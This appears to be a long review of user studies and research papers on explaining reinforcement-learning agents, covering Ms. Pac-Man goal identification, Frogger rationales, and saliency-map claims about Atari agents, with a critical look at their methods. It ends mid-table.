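| Comparison | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Selected clips against random clips | Object score 2.50 against 1.50 | 3.63 against 3.17 out of 5 |
| Selected clips with saliency maps against the same clips without | Object score 2.55 against 2.50 | 3.52 against 3.63 out of 5 |
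| Reward bars against selected clips alone | Clearly higher | Almost equal, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 |
| Olson's counterfactual images against none | 1.18 against 0.80 out of 3 | 3.20 against 3.77 out of 5 |
| GANterfactual-RL images against none | 1.65 against 0.80 out of 3 | Probably lower |
| Strategic states against decision rules | Higher | Higher on all four scales |
| RACCER against GANterfactual-RL | Better at predicting moves, no better at choosing agents | Higher for usefulness, detail and completeness |

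Understanding and satisfaction conflicted most for the counterfactual images. Huber and colleagues expected these images to increase satisfaction and tested only for that (p = 0.996). A test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.004, so the people who saw these images, who understood the agents best, were probably less satisfied than those who saw plain frames. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images. The people who saw plain frames had nothing difficult to interpret, and they probably had no way of knowing that they had identified little more than a quarter of the agents.

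Confidence was also a poor guide to performance in the saliency-map study. It hardly differed between the groups, although their average object scores ranged from 0.73 to 2.55. People who saw selected clips without maps were slightly more confident than the rest when analysing the agents, and they also gave the most answers without a proper reason.

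## Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent from an explanation

Towers and colleagues tested more directly whether people know when they have understood an agent. They showed 100 people frames from Ms. Pac-Man, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of four goals the agent had: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. People also rated their confidence in each answer. In the earlier Pac-Man studies, people had mostly been asked to say which objects an agent valued or to choose between two agents.

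### Twenty frames and four agents

The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps with a Q-value method like that of Mnih and colleagues. Towers (2025) describes the training and results more fully in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. For example, Ms. Pac-Man always opens the same way, so an ordinary trained agent played the first 100 to 400 steps before the agent whose goal was to lose a life took over. Otherwise that agent would have seen little of the game.

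The researchers took five frames from each agent's play, favouring frames that differed from one another and in which the choice of move mattered a lot. They then produced four types of explanation for each of the four agents on all 20 frames, which made 320 questions. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation, and five people answered each question.

Because each frame appeared equally often with every agent, someone who judged by the frames alone would be right 25 percent of the time, however well they knew the game. Any real improvement on that must come from the explanation. The drawback is that in three quarters of the questions, the agent was in a position that a different agent had reached. It may have met few such positions in training, so its Q-values could be less reliable there.

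The table shows how many answers were right for each agent, out of about 100:

| Agent's trained goal | Clips from similar moments | Reward forecast | Next-action sentence | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| Average accuracy | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

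Nobody got more than nine of the 16 questions right. The 51 people who said they understood Ms. Pac-Man well did no better than those who had played it once or twice, and people with experience of AI did no better than people without.

### Clips from similar moments

To produce the most successful explanation, a program searches stored past play for a moment similar to the one in the frame, then shows what happened next. It compresses the activity each moment produces in the agent's network into a short list of numbers, and treats two moments as similar if their lists are similar.

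With these clips, 44 of the 100 people got at least three of their four answers right. If all 100 had guessed, about five would have done so.

But the clips are recordings of an agent playing, so the result may mean only that people learn more about a goal from watching some play than from a still frame with a chart, a sentence or a heat map. No group watched randomly chosen clips or ordinary play without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the search for similar moments helped.

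People who watched the dot-eating agent chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" slightly more often than the right answer, by 46 to 41. The opposite mistake was much rarer, at 14. An agent that clears the maze also eats the pills it passes. The choice of frames may have added to the confusion, because high-stakes moments probably tend to have a ghost or a pill nearby.

For the agent trained to lose a life, 28 answers were "eat energy pills and ghosts" and 21 were "survive". Both mistakes make sense. The agent heads for ghosts, as an agent trained to eat them would. When the ghosts turn blue they can't kill it, so it should keep away from them until they change back, which looks like caution. An agent trained to eat ghosts should chase blue ones and avoid ordinary ones, and an agent trained to lose a life should do the opposite, so the colour of the ghosts distinguishes these goals.

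One participant asked, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" The researchers had also seen the agents make moves that didn't serve their goals, and they suggest training for 200 million steps in future. If a survival agent ran into a ghost by mistake, a viewer who chose "lose a life" as its goal got no credit, even though that was a reasonable reading of the clip.

### A forecast of future rewards

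A Q-value is a total, so it doesn't show when the agent expects each reward. Towers illustrates this with a drone that can collect either one coin on each of four moves or a treasure chest worth four coins on the last move. With a discount of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 and the chest 3.26, so the values are close even though the drone collects different rewards at different times.

*Temporal reward decomposition*, the method in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), keeps the time steps apart. The network gives a separate estimate for each future step, and these add up to the usual Q-value:

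Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

Here E[R₁] is the reward the agent expects one step from now, and γ is the discount. In the experiment, people saw a chart of the next 40 expected rewards and a short summary written by the language model GPT-4o. In one of Towers's examples, the summary describes rewards that peak about every six or seven steps.

In principle, people could identify all four agents from such a chart. It should show an expected reward of 1 every two or three steps for the dot eater, and every 20 to 30 steps for the pill and ghost eater. The expected reward should be a steady 0.5 per step for the survival agent and a steady −0.5 for the agent trained to lose a life. However, people had to connect these patterns with the goals, and several said they couldn't read the charts.

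The forecast mainly helped people identify the agent whose goal was "lose a life", the only goal with negative rewards. People identified that agent correctly 51 times, compared with 27 to 31 times for each of the others. For the three agents with positive rewards, people chose "lose a life" in only 24 of about 300 answers. Of the remaining answers, 32 percent were right, close to the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the other three goals. So people used the sign of the rewards at least some of the time, but apparently learned nothing from their size or timing.

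Unlike a clip, a forecast reflects the reward function, so a skilled reader could use it to recover the goal the agent was trained on even if the policy had come to pursue something else.

### A sentence naming the next move

The simplest explanation stated the agent's next move, such as "move right". Gyevnar and Towers had recommended that every study include a baseline group that gets no explanation, and suggested that a sentence like this could serve as the baseline. Such a sentence shows what people can do with very little information, but it can't replace watching the agent play.

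Participants named the agent's goal correctly 28.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. On nine of the 20 frames, at least two agents had the same best move, so the sentences explaining them were identical. Some participants also complained that the move described in the sentence would take Pac-Man into a wall.

Each goal was the right answer about 100 times, but people chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times, and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. The preference for "survive" explains much of their apparent success at identifying the survival agent's goal. They chose it for 46 percent of that agent's moves and 33 percent of the other agents' moves.

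Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than trying to die. Another explanation Towers considers is that the dot eater and the survival agent had the same best move on five frames. That could lead people to confuse those two agents, but it doesn't explain why people also attributed these goals to the other two agents.

Across both types of explanation, people chose "survive" 251 times, "eat dots" 223 times, "eat energy pills and ghosts" 165 times and "lose a life" 161 times. With saliency maps, "lose a life" was the least popular answer, at 75. A bias towards goals a human player would have is plausible, but hunting ghosts is also such a goal, and people chose it about as rarely as losing a life. They therefore seem to have favoured the two most obvious aims in the game, and the evidence that they were especially reluctant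 to choose an irrational one is weaker.

A viewer who learns almost nothing from an explanation falls back on prior beliefs. The expectation that game-playing agents play well will usually be right outside this experiment, but it is least useful when a researcher is looking for an agent that has learned something strange.

### SARFA and what it leaves out

The saliency maps came from SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), which Puri and colleagues designed to avoid the problems they saw in older methods. SARFA scores the effect of changing part of the picture differently from those methods.

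SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, with higher Q-values getting larger shares:

P(chosen move) = exp(Q of chosen move) / Σ exp(Q of each move)

It then measures Δp, how far the chosen move's share falls when part of the picture changes. It also measures D, how much the change shifts the balance among the other moves. The saliency is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D).

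The score is high only if the change hurts the chosen move in particular and leaves the balance among the others alone.

Suppose Pac-Man turns left, with a Q-value of 3 for left and 1 each for right and up. Left has a share of 0.79. If removing a cherry lowers the value of left to 1, left's share drops to 0.33 and the cherry's saliency is 0.62. If removing a distant ghost raises all three values by 3, the shares stay the same and the ghost's saliency is 0. The formula of Iyer and colleagues would give the ghost a higher saliency than the cherry.

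SARFA can also understate the importance of things that did matter. A ghost blocking the way right may be the reason the agent didn't turn right. If removing that ghost would raise the value of moving right from 1 to 3, SARFA gives the ghost a saliency of 0.45, slightly less than the 0.48 it would get if SARFA ignored the other moves.

Earlier results gave good reason to expect SARFA to do well. In a benchmark of saliency maps for Atari agents, Huber and colleagues found that it gave the best results for the values of actions, although no method did well on every measure. In an experiment by Puri and colleagues, chess players did best with SARFA's maps and solved puzzles about ten seconds faster than players without maps. But naming an agent's goal means accounting for many moves, not just finding one good move as in a chess puzzle.

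For all four Ms. Pac-Man agents, the most popular answer with a saliency map was wrong:

| Agent's trained goal | Most chosen goal | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts (30) | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive (33) | 21 |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts (33) | 27 |
| Lose a life | Eat dots (37) | 16 |

The results don't establish Towers and colleagues' conclusion that people consistently misread the maps because their view of which features matter for a goal differed from the network's. If people had been guessing, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. The mix of answers also didn't clearly depend on which agent the map came from. If the answers are treated as independent, differences this large between the agents would arise by chance about one time in five. People may have been ignoring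 the maps and judging by the frames.

A map of this type also doesn't show whether the agent is seeking or avoiding a highlighted object. A ghost can be important both to an agent that flees from it and to one whose goal is to be caught, and SARFA would highlight it in both cases. One participant couldn't tell whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or things the agent was interested in.

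### Sure and wrong

People said they were "confident" or "very confident" in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and about 38 percent of those answers were right. The explanations differed a great deal:

| Explanation | Answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of "very confident" answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips from similar moments | 68% | 57% | 60.3% (58 answers) |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 35.5% (31) |
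| Next-action sentence | 55% | 28% | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 24.4% (45) |

The rating scale had no percentages, so "confident" may have meant only that one answer seemed more likely than the rest. But that doesn't justify the ratings of people who were "very confident" when given a saliency map or a next-action sentence, since they did no better than guessing among four options.

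With clips, accuracy mostly rose with confidence, from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. The exception was the five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right. With the next-action sentence, accuracy stayed at about 29 percent across the three middle ratings. Towers and colleagues report that it fell as confidence rose, but that fall depends on only 57 answers at the two ends of the scale.

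*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a similar problem with explanations of machine-learning models. People became overconfident in wrong interpretations of what an explanation left unspecified, especially when the explanation showed which features were important. A saliency map shows which features are important and leaves the agent's goal unspecified.

Participants' ratings of each explanation as a whole were no more reliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well the clips helped them understand at 3.56 and the next-action sentence at 3.50, although accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They gave the reward forecast the lowest average rating, 3.01, although it came second in accuracy. The 13 people who said they had not understood the forecast at all got 42 percent of their answers right, compared with 31 percent for the 34 who said they had mostly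 understood it. These groups are small, but people who felt they understood the forecast did not appear to use it better.

### Haste and short tests

Each person answered only four questions per type of explanation. This has little effect on the averages, which come from about 400 answers each, but it makes individual scores unreliable. Someone who identifies the right goal half the time would still get at most one of four questions right 31 percent of the time. That noise weakens any measured link between a person's ratings and accuracy. Across all 16 questions, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.159, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 100 people. The true correlation could be somewhat higher.

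Towers and colleagues tested at the start whether participants understood the task, but included no attention checks later. Half the participants finished the survey in about 14 minutes or less, and the average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to around 15. People who took longer tended to do better (correlation 0.325). The researchers dismiss this correlation as weak, but with 100 people it would rarely arise by chance. More careful participants might therefore have scored higher.

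Haste is a poor explanation for the differences between the four types, however, because the same people answered questions about all of them in random order. Poor instructions are a more serious possibility, because several participants said the task confused them, and the survey asked about the agent's "strategy" although the researchers wanted to know its goal. A clearer introduction might have helped most with the reward forecast, which required the most technical knowledge.

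Towers had developed the two most accurate types of explanation, the clips and the forecast. The scoring left little room for favouritism, but the researchers chose how to introduce and display each explanation, and those choices could have favoured these two. Another team could check the result by repeating the test with its own saliency map and instructions.

### Why opinions need a test beside them

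Gyevnar and Towers made the general case for such tests before the results appeared, arguing that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", meaning whether it changes what people can do. They added that opinions can depend on who answers and how the question is worded.

Towers's earlier survey asked 26 students to rate explanations of agents in three other Atari games, but didn't test what the students had understood. Clips averaged 3.5 out of 5, and two kinds of saliency map averaged 2.5. Clips also did better than saliency maps in the later goal test, so the ratings agreed with the test on that comparison. But ranking explanations by their ratings would have wrongly put the next-action sentence above the reward forecast.

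Research outside games has found the same mismatch. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people said they were satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which give no useful information, and satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often explanations were correct. Among people whose explanations were correct only 55 percent of the time, 37 percent still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those whose explanations were always correct. Ratings tracked people's ability to predict the AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct and people predicted well. Similarly, in the Ms. Pac-Man result, confidence was a useful guide mainly with clips, the only type of explanation from which people learned a good deal.

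Researchers still rely on opinions to assess explanations. *CausalXRL* (2026), for instance, measured explainability by asking participants whether its explanations were satisfying, gave enough information and helped them understand the agents.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep such questions but pair them with a test. They warn that someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment couldn't check this because no participant rated their confidence without seeing an explanation.

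## Agents that give reasons for their moves in words

The next-action sentences in the Ms. Pac-Man test, such as "move right", gave no reason for the move. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a neural network to give reasons for an agent's moves, using reasons that people had given for their own. They worked with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps between floating logs to cross a river. They define a rationalization as an explanation of the agent's behaviour as if a person had been playing, which need not reflect how the agent decided.

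### How players' comments became an agent's reasons

Twelve people played Frogger while thinking aloud, producing 225 moves with comments. The researchers turned the comments into a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable sentence for any move in any situation, and trained the network on the grammar's sentences. In new situations, the network's sentence matched the right rule 69 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always using the most common rule. The network had therefore learned what a player might say at that point in the game, rather than why the agent moved.

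In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with comments from real players. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could explain it aloud. Software transcribed what they said, and the players corrected the text. This produced more than 2,000 moves with explanations.

The network works like a translation program. It takes in the board, written as a row of symbols, along with the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. An encoder turns this input into numbers, and a decoder uses them to produce a sentence word by word. Training adjusts both until the sentences resemble what players said in similar situations.

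The researchers built a focused version, which received only the 7 by 7 squares around the frog, and a complete version, which received the whole board. For one move to the right, the focused version's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete version's reason was that a more central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

### A convincing reason and a true one

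If the frog moved right because of the cars, it might not have done so on an empty road. If it wanted a central position, it would probably have moved right anyway. Training could not teach the network which of these reasons was true of the agent, because the network receives the situation s and the move a but nothing about the policy π that chose the move:

rationale = G(s, a), where a = π(s)

Two policies that make the same move in the same situation therefore get the same rationale, whatever their goals. A similar network for Pac-Man would generate the same rationale for the dot collector and the survivor when they went down a corridor in the same situation. That rationale would refer to dots or ghosts depending on what human players tend to say there.

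Such a rationale can still be true. An agent that loses reward when a car hits it has probably learned to avoid cars, as a person would. But Ehsan and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent could learn to play Frogger well from a limited window around the frog. If the complete version explained that agent's move by a log outside the window, the rationale would be false, however sensible it sounded.

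Researchers could test the focused version's reason by removing the cars and checking whether the frog still moved right, but neither study did this. In the 2019 study, people saw explanations of moves made by human players, so there was no trained policy that the reasons could describe correctly or incorrectly.

### What made a rationale persuasive

Ehsan and colleagues asked 128 people to rate rationales for five moves. Each move came with three: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' comments, and the comment that three researchers had agreed was best. Half the participants saw the focused version's rationales and half the complete version's. They rated each rationale in four ways, on a scale of five points, and explained their ratings:

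| Rating | What people were judging | What tended to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Whether the character could do its task | Awareness of danger and planning ahead |
| Human-likeness | Whether a person seemed to have written the rationale | Familiar ways of putting things; for some people, spelling mistakes |
| Adequate justification | Whether it justified the move | Details that fitted the situation |
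| Understandability | Whether it helped them understand why the agent acted | Reasons they would have given themselves |

The network's rationales scored higher than the random comments on all four ratings (p < 0.001) and lower than the best human comments. The random comments were easy to outscore because they often had nothing to do with the situation. People also seem to have rated the three rationales relative to one another, since the same human comments scored lower when they appeared beside the complete version's rationales.

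The understandability ratings come closest to measuring people's mental models, but they depended partly on whether the reason was familiar. One participant judged the rationales by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" A high rating could therefore mean that the rationale confirmed what the viewer already believed. Participants didn't have to predict any moves, so the study can't show whether the rationales improved their understanding.

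In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly. Forty-eight had more confidence in the agent that gave the complete version's rationales, and 15 in the agent that gave the focused version's. One participant wrote that the first agent "thinks about future steps" and the second was "prone to mistakes", although both agents made the same moves.

The researchers were pleased that people noticed the complete version's wider view without being told about it. But people attributed that view to the agent, when it belonged to the network that wrote the sentences. Another participant preferred detailed rationales after a failure, to "fix a problem within that reasoning". The agent may never have used that reasoning, so correcting it might not change the agent's moves.

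### Three robots with the same policy

*Rationalization* also included a study in which 53 people watched videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers, in a disguised version of Frogger. The robots made identical moves and differed only in the words or numbers that accompanied them. The first gave rationales, the second announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. People were most satisfied with the rationales and least satisfied with the numbers.

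Some people felt the rationales let them into the robot's mind, and one said the first robot "felt like a friend". These remarks may describe an experience more than a belief. The interviews in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) with fans of Neuro-sama, a streamer run by a language model, included the view that it has no emotions but feels as if it does.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) repeated the robot comparison with 96 students on an AI course and 83 people who knew nothing about AI or programming. The numbers that the third robot displayed were the Q-values that determined every robot's moves, though nobody told the participants this. Few people could use the information in that form.

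The students ranked the robot with rationales first for confidence, intelligence, friendliness, understandability and deserving a second chance. Friendliness was the only measure on which the other group clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its moves. The students thought the robot with numbers was more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = 0.011), although they found it harder to understand. One student thought it "should theoretically succeed more than the others". A participant without AI knowledge wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

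The rankings exaggerate how far people were misled, because participants couldn't rank the robots equally even if they realised that all three were equally capable. The researchers had also told participants to pay special attention to the explanations. The written comments are better evidence that some participants believed the robots differed in ability.

### Sentences based on sources of reward

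Riedl, a co-author of the Frogger studies, later worked on a method that ties the words to the agent's training. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network, an "influence predictor", for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. It learns from the agent's own experience by this rule:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × max U_c(s′, a′)

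Here r_c is the reward from source c. The rule ignores the sign of the reward, so U_c measures how strongly that source affects a position, whether the effect is good or bad.

Suppose a user asks why the agent went down instead of up. The program simulates both routes and averages the danger's influence along each. If the influence is 0.5, 1 and 0.5 on the way up and 0.125 throughout the way down, the averages are about 0.67 and 0.125. The program then reports that going up passes through areas influenced by danger and that going down "feels safer". The word "feels" is figurative, but the comparison is based on numbers that another researcher could check.

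To test whether the predictors matched the agent, the researchers added up the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and chose the move with the highest total. That move matched the agent's 72 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time when at least one influence was fairly strong. The mismatch may partly be because the predictors used a discount of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away counts for about 0.1 percent of its value in the explanation but 90 percent in the agent's estimates. Like the reward forecasts for Ms. Pac-Man, the sentences also reflect the goal the agent was trained on, which may not be the goal it pursues.

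Eighty-one people watched an agent cross a small grid to a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down, without knowing which coloured shapes were dangerous. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong, to make them revise their ideas, and scored the next two. Of the 21 people who saw sentences giving the agent's reasons, 18 (86 percent) got both right, compared with 11 of the 20 (55 percent) who saw no explanation (p < 0.05). People who saw heat maps or average Q-values fell in between, at 63 and 67 percent, and the sentences were not significantly better than either. The sentences named the dangerous shape, which made the task easy for the people who saw them.

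On average, people rated the sentences highest on every question except trust. They were significantly more satisfied with the sentences than with heat maps, but no explanation significantly changed how well they thought they could judge when to trust the agent.

### Showing the scene the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* used images instead of words to explain why an agent had failed. A world model predicts the next scene from the current scene and a move. The researchers also trained a reverse model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the scene before a move from the scene after it. When a user says what the agent should have done, the world model predicts the result, and the reverse model generates a scene that could have led to that result. In one hypothetical case, the generated scene would show that the agent had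 expected a pallet of a different colour.

Seventy people tried to work out why agents had failed to make coffee in a game. The recipes were odd, so participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers had trained the agents in kitchens that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw, beside each snapshot, the scene the agent had expected. Everyone chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a guess would get both right about 6 percent of the time.

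| Change to the kitchen | Correct without expected scenes | Correct with expected scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary object removed | 3% | 27% |
| Necessary object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Necessary object blocked | 27% | 62% |
| Necessary object removed | 42% | 84% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

The expected scenes clearly helped, but people could have found many of the answers by comparing two pictures, without understanding how the agent chose its moves. Huber and colleagues fed their counterfactual images back to the agent to check that it would have made the desired move. The researchers here don't report doing this with their generated scenes.

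People who saw the expected scenes were more satisfied (p = 0.004) and reported more trust (p = 0.034). The extra trust is odd, since they had better evidence that moving one object could defeat the agent. One of the statements they rated referred to "the tool", so they may have meant that they trusted the error reports rather than the agent.

Counterfactuals do not always help people diagnose failures. In *ACTER* (2024), people saw car crashes in a highway simulation, with explanations of how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. The researchers note that people had to reason about a long chain of events, whereas the coffee study put each expected scene next to the real one.

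### When a language model assumes the obvious goal

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain an agent's moves in words based on its behavior, without looking inside it. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent's moves. For each move, the path through the tree gives a short list of rules, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble, and a language model turns this list into an explanation.

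They tested this in a rescue game where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the right answers. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, some explored every room first, and some walked a fixed route and ignored everything else. A human expert checked whether explanations by the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy. The first two rows of the table cover moments when rescuing and exploring would lead to the same move:

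| Agent's strategy | With rules from the tree | With examples of the agent's moves | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Walk a fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the rules, GPT-4 nearly always assumed that an agent in a rescue game was trying to rescue people. People who learned little from explanations of Ms. Pac-Man showed a similar preference for "survive" and "eat dots". GPT-4's explanations of the "rescue at once" agents looked fairly good only because those agents happened to have the obvious goal.

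Given examples of an agent walking a fixed route, GPT-4 correctly predicted the next move 65 percent of the time but never identified the reason for the move.

### Whether people noticed false explanations

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high with explanations based on the tree as with no explanation, explanations based on example moves, or the rules put into stock phrases. The main text and the appendix assign the exact figures to different comparisons, but all three differences were significant. People did about as well with the tree-based explanations as with ones written by a human expert, although the comparison was too small to rule out a difference.

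People showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those based on examples (p = 0.28), although the tree-based ones led to far better predictions. They clearly preferred the expert's explanations, which had no proven advantage for prediction. In interviews, some people admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much as the correct one, because it could have been true of some other agent, as nearly any sensible explanation could.

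The participants also marked statements they thought were false or illogical, and their marks had no significant relation to the real errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors, but the evidence is too weak to show this. A real error multiplied the odds of a mark by an estimated 1.6, with a margin of error from about 0.25 to 10, so people may have been much better at spotting errors than the estimate suggests. Real errors also had no significant effect on people's predictions, perhaps because many concerned details that did not affect the next move.

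A language model playing a game can write out its reasoning as it goes, but that text may not determine its moves. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of such a text matter. In each of 50 questions, readers chose which of four earlier steps would change a later step if it were removed. The researchers concluded that people often come away from these texts with a wrong account of how the model reasoned. Their example was an arithmetic problem about a runner's sprints, and nobody seems to have tried the same test with people watching a language model play a game.

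## What researchers concluded from saliency maps of Atari agents

Researchers also form and publish beliefs about the agents they study. Between 2015 and 2019, many of these beliefs rested partly on saliency maps of Atari agents. These papers record what people who build agents conclude after watching them and how often they check those conclusions, although none was written to study expert judgement.

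### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good way to score is to open a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and bounces between the bricks and the ceiling. The agent that Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015 played this way. That February, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* described the tunnel to the public as one of the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

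This implies that the agent opens the gap to get reward later, which is partly right, since Q-values include future reward. But an agent could learn that certain shots towards the left lead to high reward without having any general idea of a tunnel.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer of a similar agent's network at 120,000 moments of play, and drew a chart that placed moments with similar numbers close together. Once the agent entered one region of the chart, it stayed there until it had finished a tunnel on the left. Its value estimate rose as the bricks in the tunnel disappeared and peaked when the tunnel opened. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a two-stage policy of digging the tunnel and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

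The chart is better evidence than a recording because it shows that the network itself separates the two stages. But the stages look different on the screen and lead to different amounts of reward, so any network that predicted reward well would probably separate them. The chart can't show whether the agent would use a tunnel anywhere else.

Greydanus and colleagues expected their saliency maps to highlight possible tunnel sites from early in the game. Instead, the agent seemed to enter a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. In their example, the value map was fairly dim at first, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. However, a bright spot on the value map shows only that the expected reward depends on that part of the wall, not that the agent is aiming there.

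*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) gives two accounts of tunnelling in Breakout. The researchers built networks that learn how much weight to give each part of the image, and used the weights as saliency maps. One network's map highlighted the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, and the researchers thought the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. The other network's map highlighted the upper part of the screen after several bricks there had gone, and continued to do so when the ball moved elsewhere. The researchers speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

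The two agents may really have differed, but the second network also produced much coarser maps, so the apparent difference may come from the maps. Testing both agents on a changed wall could help settle this. The wall could have a narrow, finished tunnel at one end and, at the other, a wide dent with several bricks missing but no way through for the ball. An agent that understood tunnels should aim for the tunnel, while one that aimed wherever bricks were missing should aim for the dent at least as often as the tunnel. An agent that had only memorised shots to the left would keep shooting left, whichever end had the tunnel. None of these researchers reports running such a test.

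### Two accounts of one Pong agent

Greydanus and colleagues also trained a Pong agent that won more than 95 percent of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it had learned to "lure" the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top.

The saliency maps changed the researchers' minds. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Because the movements of the ball and the opponent are fully predictable, the researchers concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of moves it had learned would win the point. They took this as evidence that it had learned to beat only this opponent, and wrote that nobody could have found this out just by watching.

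The second account is no better tested than the first. If the agent was replaying a fixed series of moves, shifting the ball by a few pixels or delaying the opponent's paddle should often make the shot fail, whereas an agent that was luring its opponent should adjust. The researchers don't report trying either change.

The maps are also weaker evidence for the second account than they seem. The blur leaves the network's memory of earlier frames intact, and that memory may still encode roughly where the ball is. In a preliminary test, the researchers found that the agent's choice of move depended on its memory most strongly just before the ball reached the paddle.

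After the winning shot, the maps highlighted the ball. The researchers thought this made sense because neither paddle could still affect the outcome. But then the agent also had no reason to base its moves on the ball, although its estimate of future reward could still depend on it. The researchers had an explanation both for when the ball was highlighted and for when it wasn't, so neither observation was a strong test of their account.

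The two accounts may be compatible. A memorised series of moves that happened to draw the opponent downwards would work as a lure even if the agent did not respond to the opponent's position.

The same team learned more from the maps by using them as hints about what to check. The maps for several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did not highlight the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the reward function and found that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. Anyone with the code can confirm this. It is less certain that the zero reward was why the agents ignored ghosts, since an agent that gets caught also loses the dots it would have eaten later.

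### Forty-six claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how often researchers checked such conclusions, and tested three of their own by altering Breakout and Amidar. They went through 90 papers that cited the work introducing four types of saliency map. Eleven of these papers used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaved. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour, and they gave further experimental evidence for only three.

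A few papers account for most of the claims. Of the 46 claims, all quoted in the appendix, 17 come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Two of the eleven papers included a check of at least one claim, which is somewhat better than the rate for individual claims, three in 46, but still poor. The survey does not cover papers published after 2019.

Yang and colleagues called the bright areas on their maps the agent's left and right "gaze". That word makes it easy to describe the agent as a person watching the road. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. When 13 cars remained, the left "gaze" moved from the cars to the counter, and Yang and colleagues wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance".

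It is easy to check whether the highlight moves at that point. It is also possible to test whether the counter affects the driving, by changing the number it displays. But Yang and colleagues' wording doesn't imply that a celebrating agent would drive any differently from one that was merely responding to the counter. Other claims on the list are easier to test:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
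|---|---|
| Enduro: the agent "celebrates in advance" | None, unless celebrating has some stated effect on its driving |
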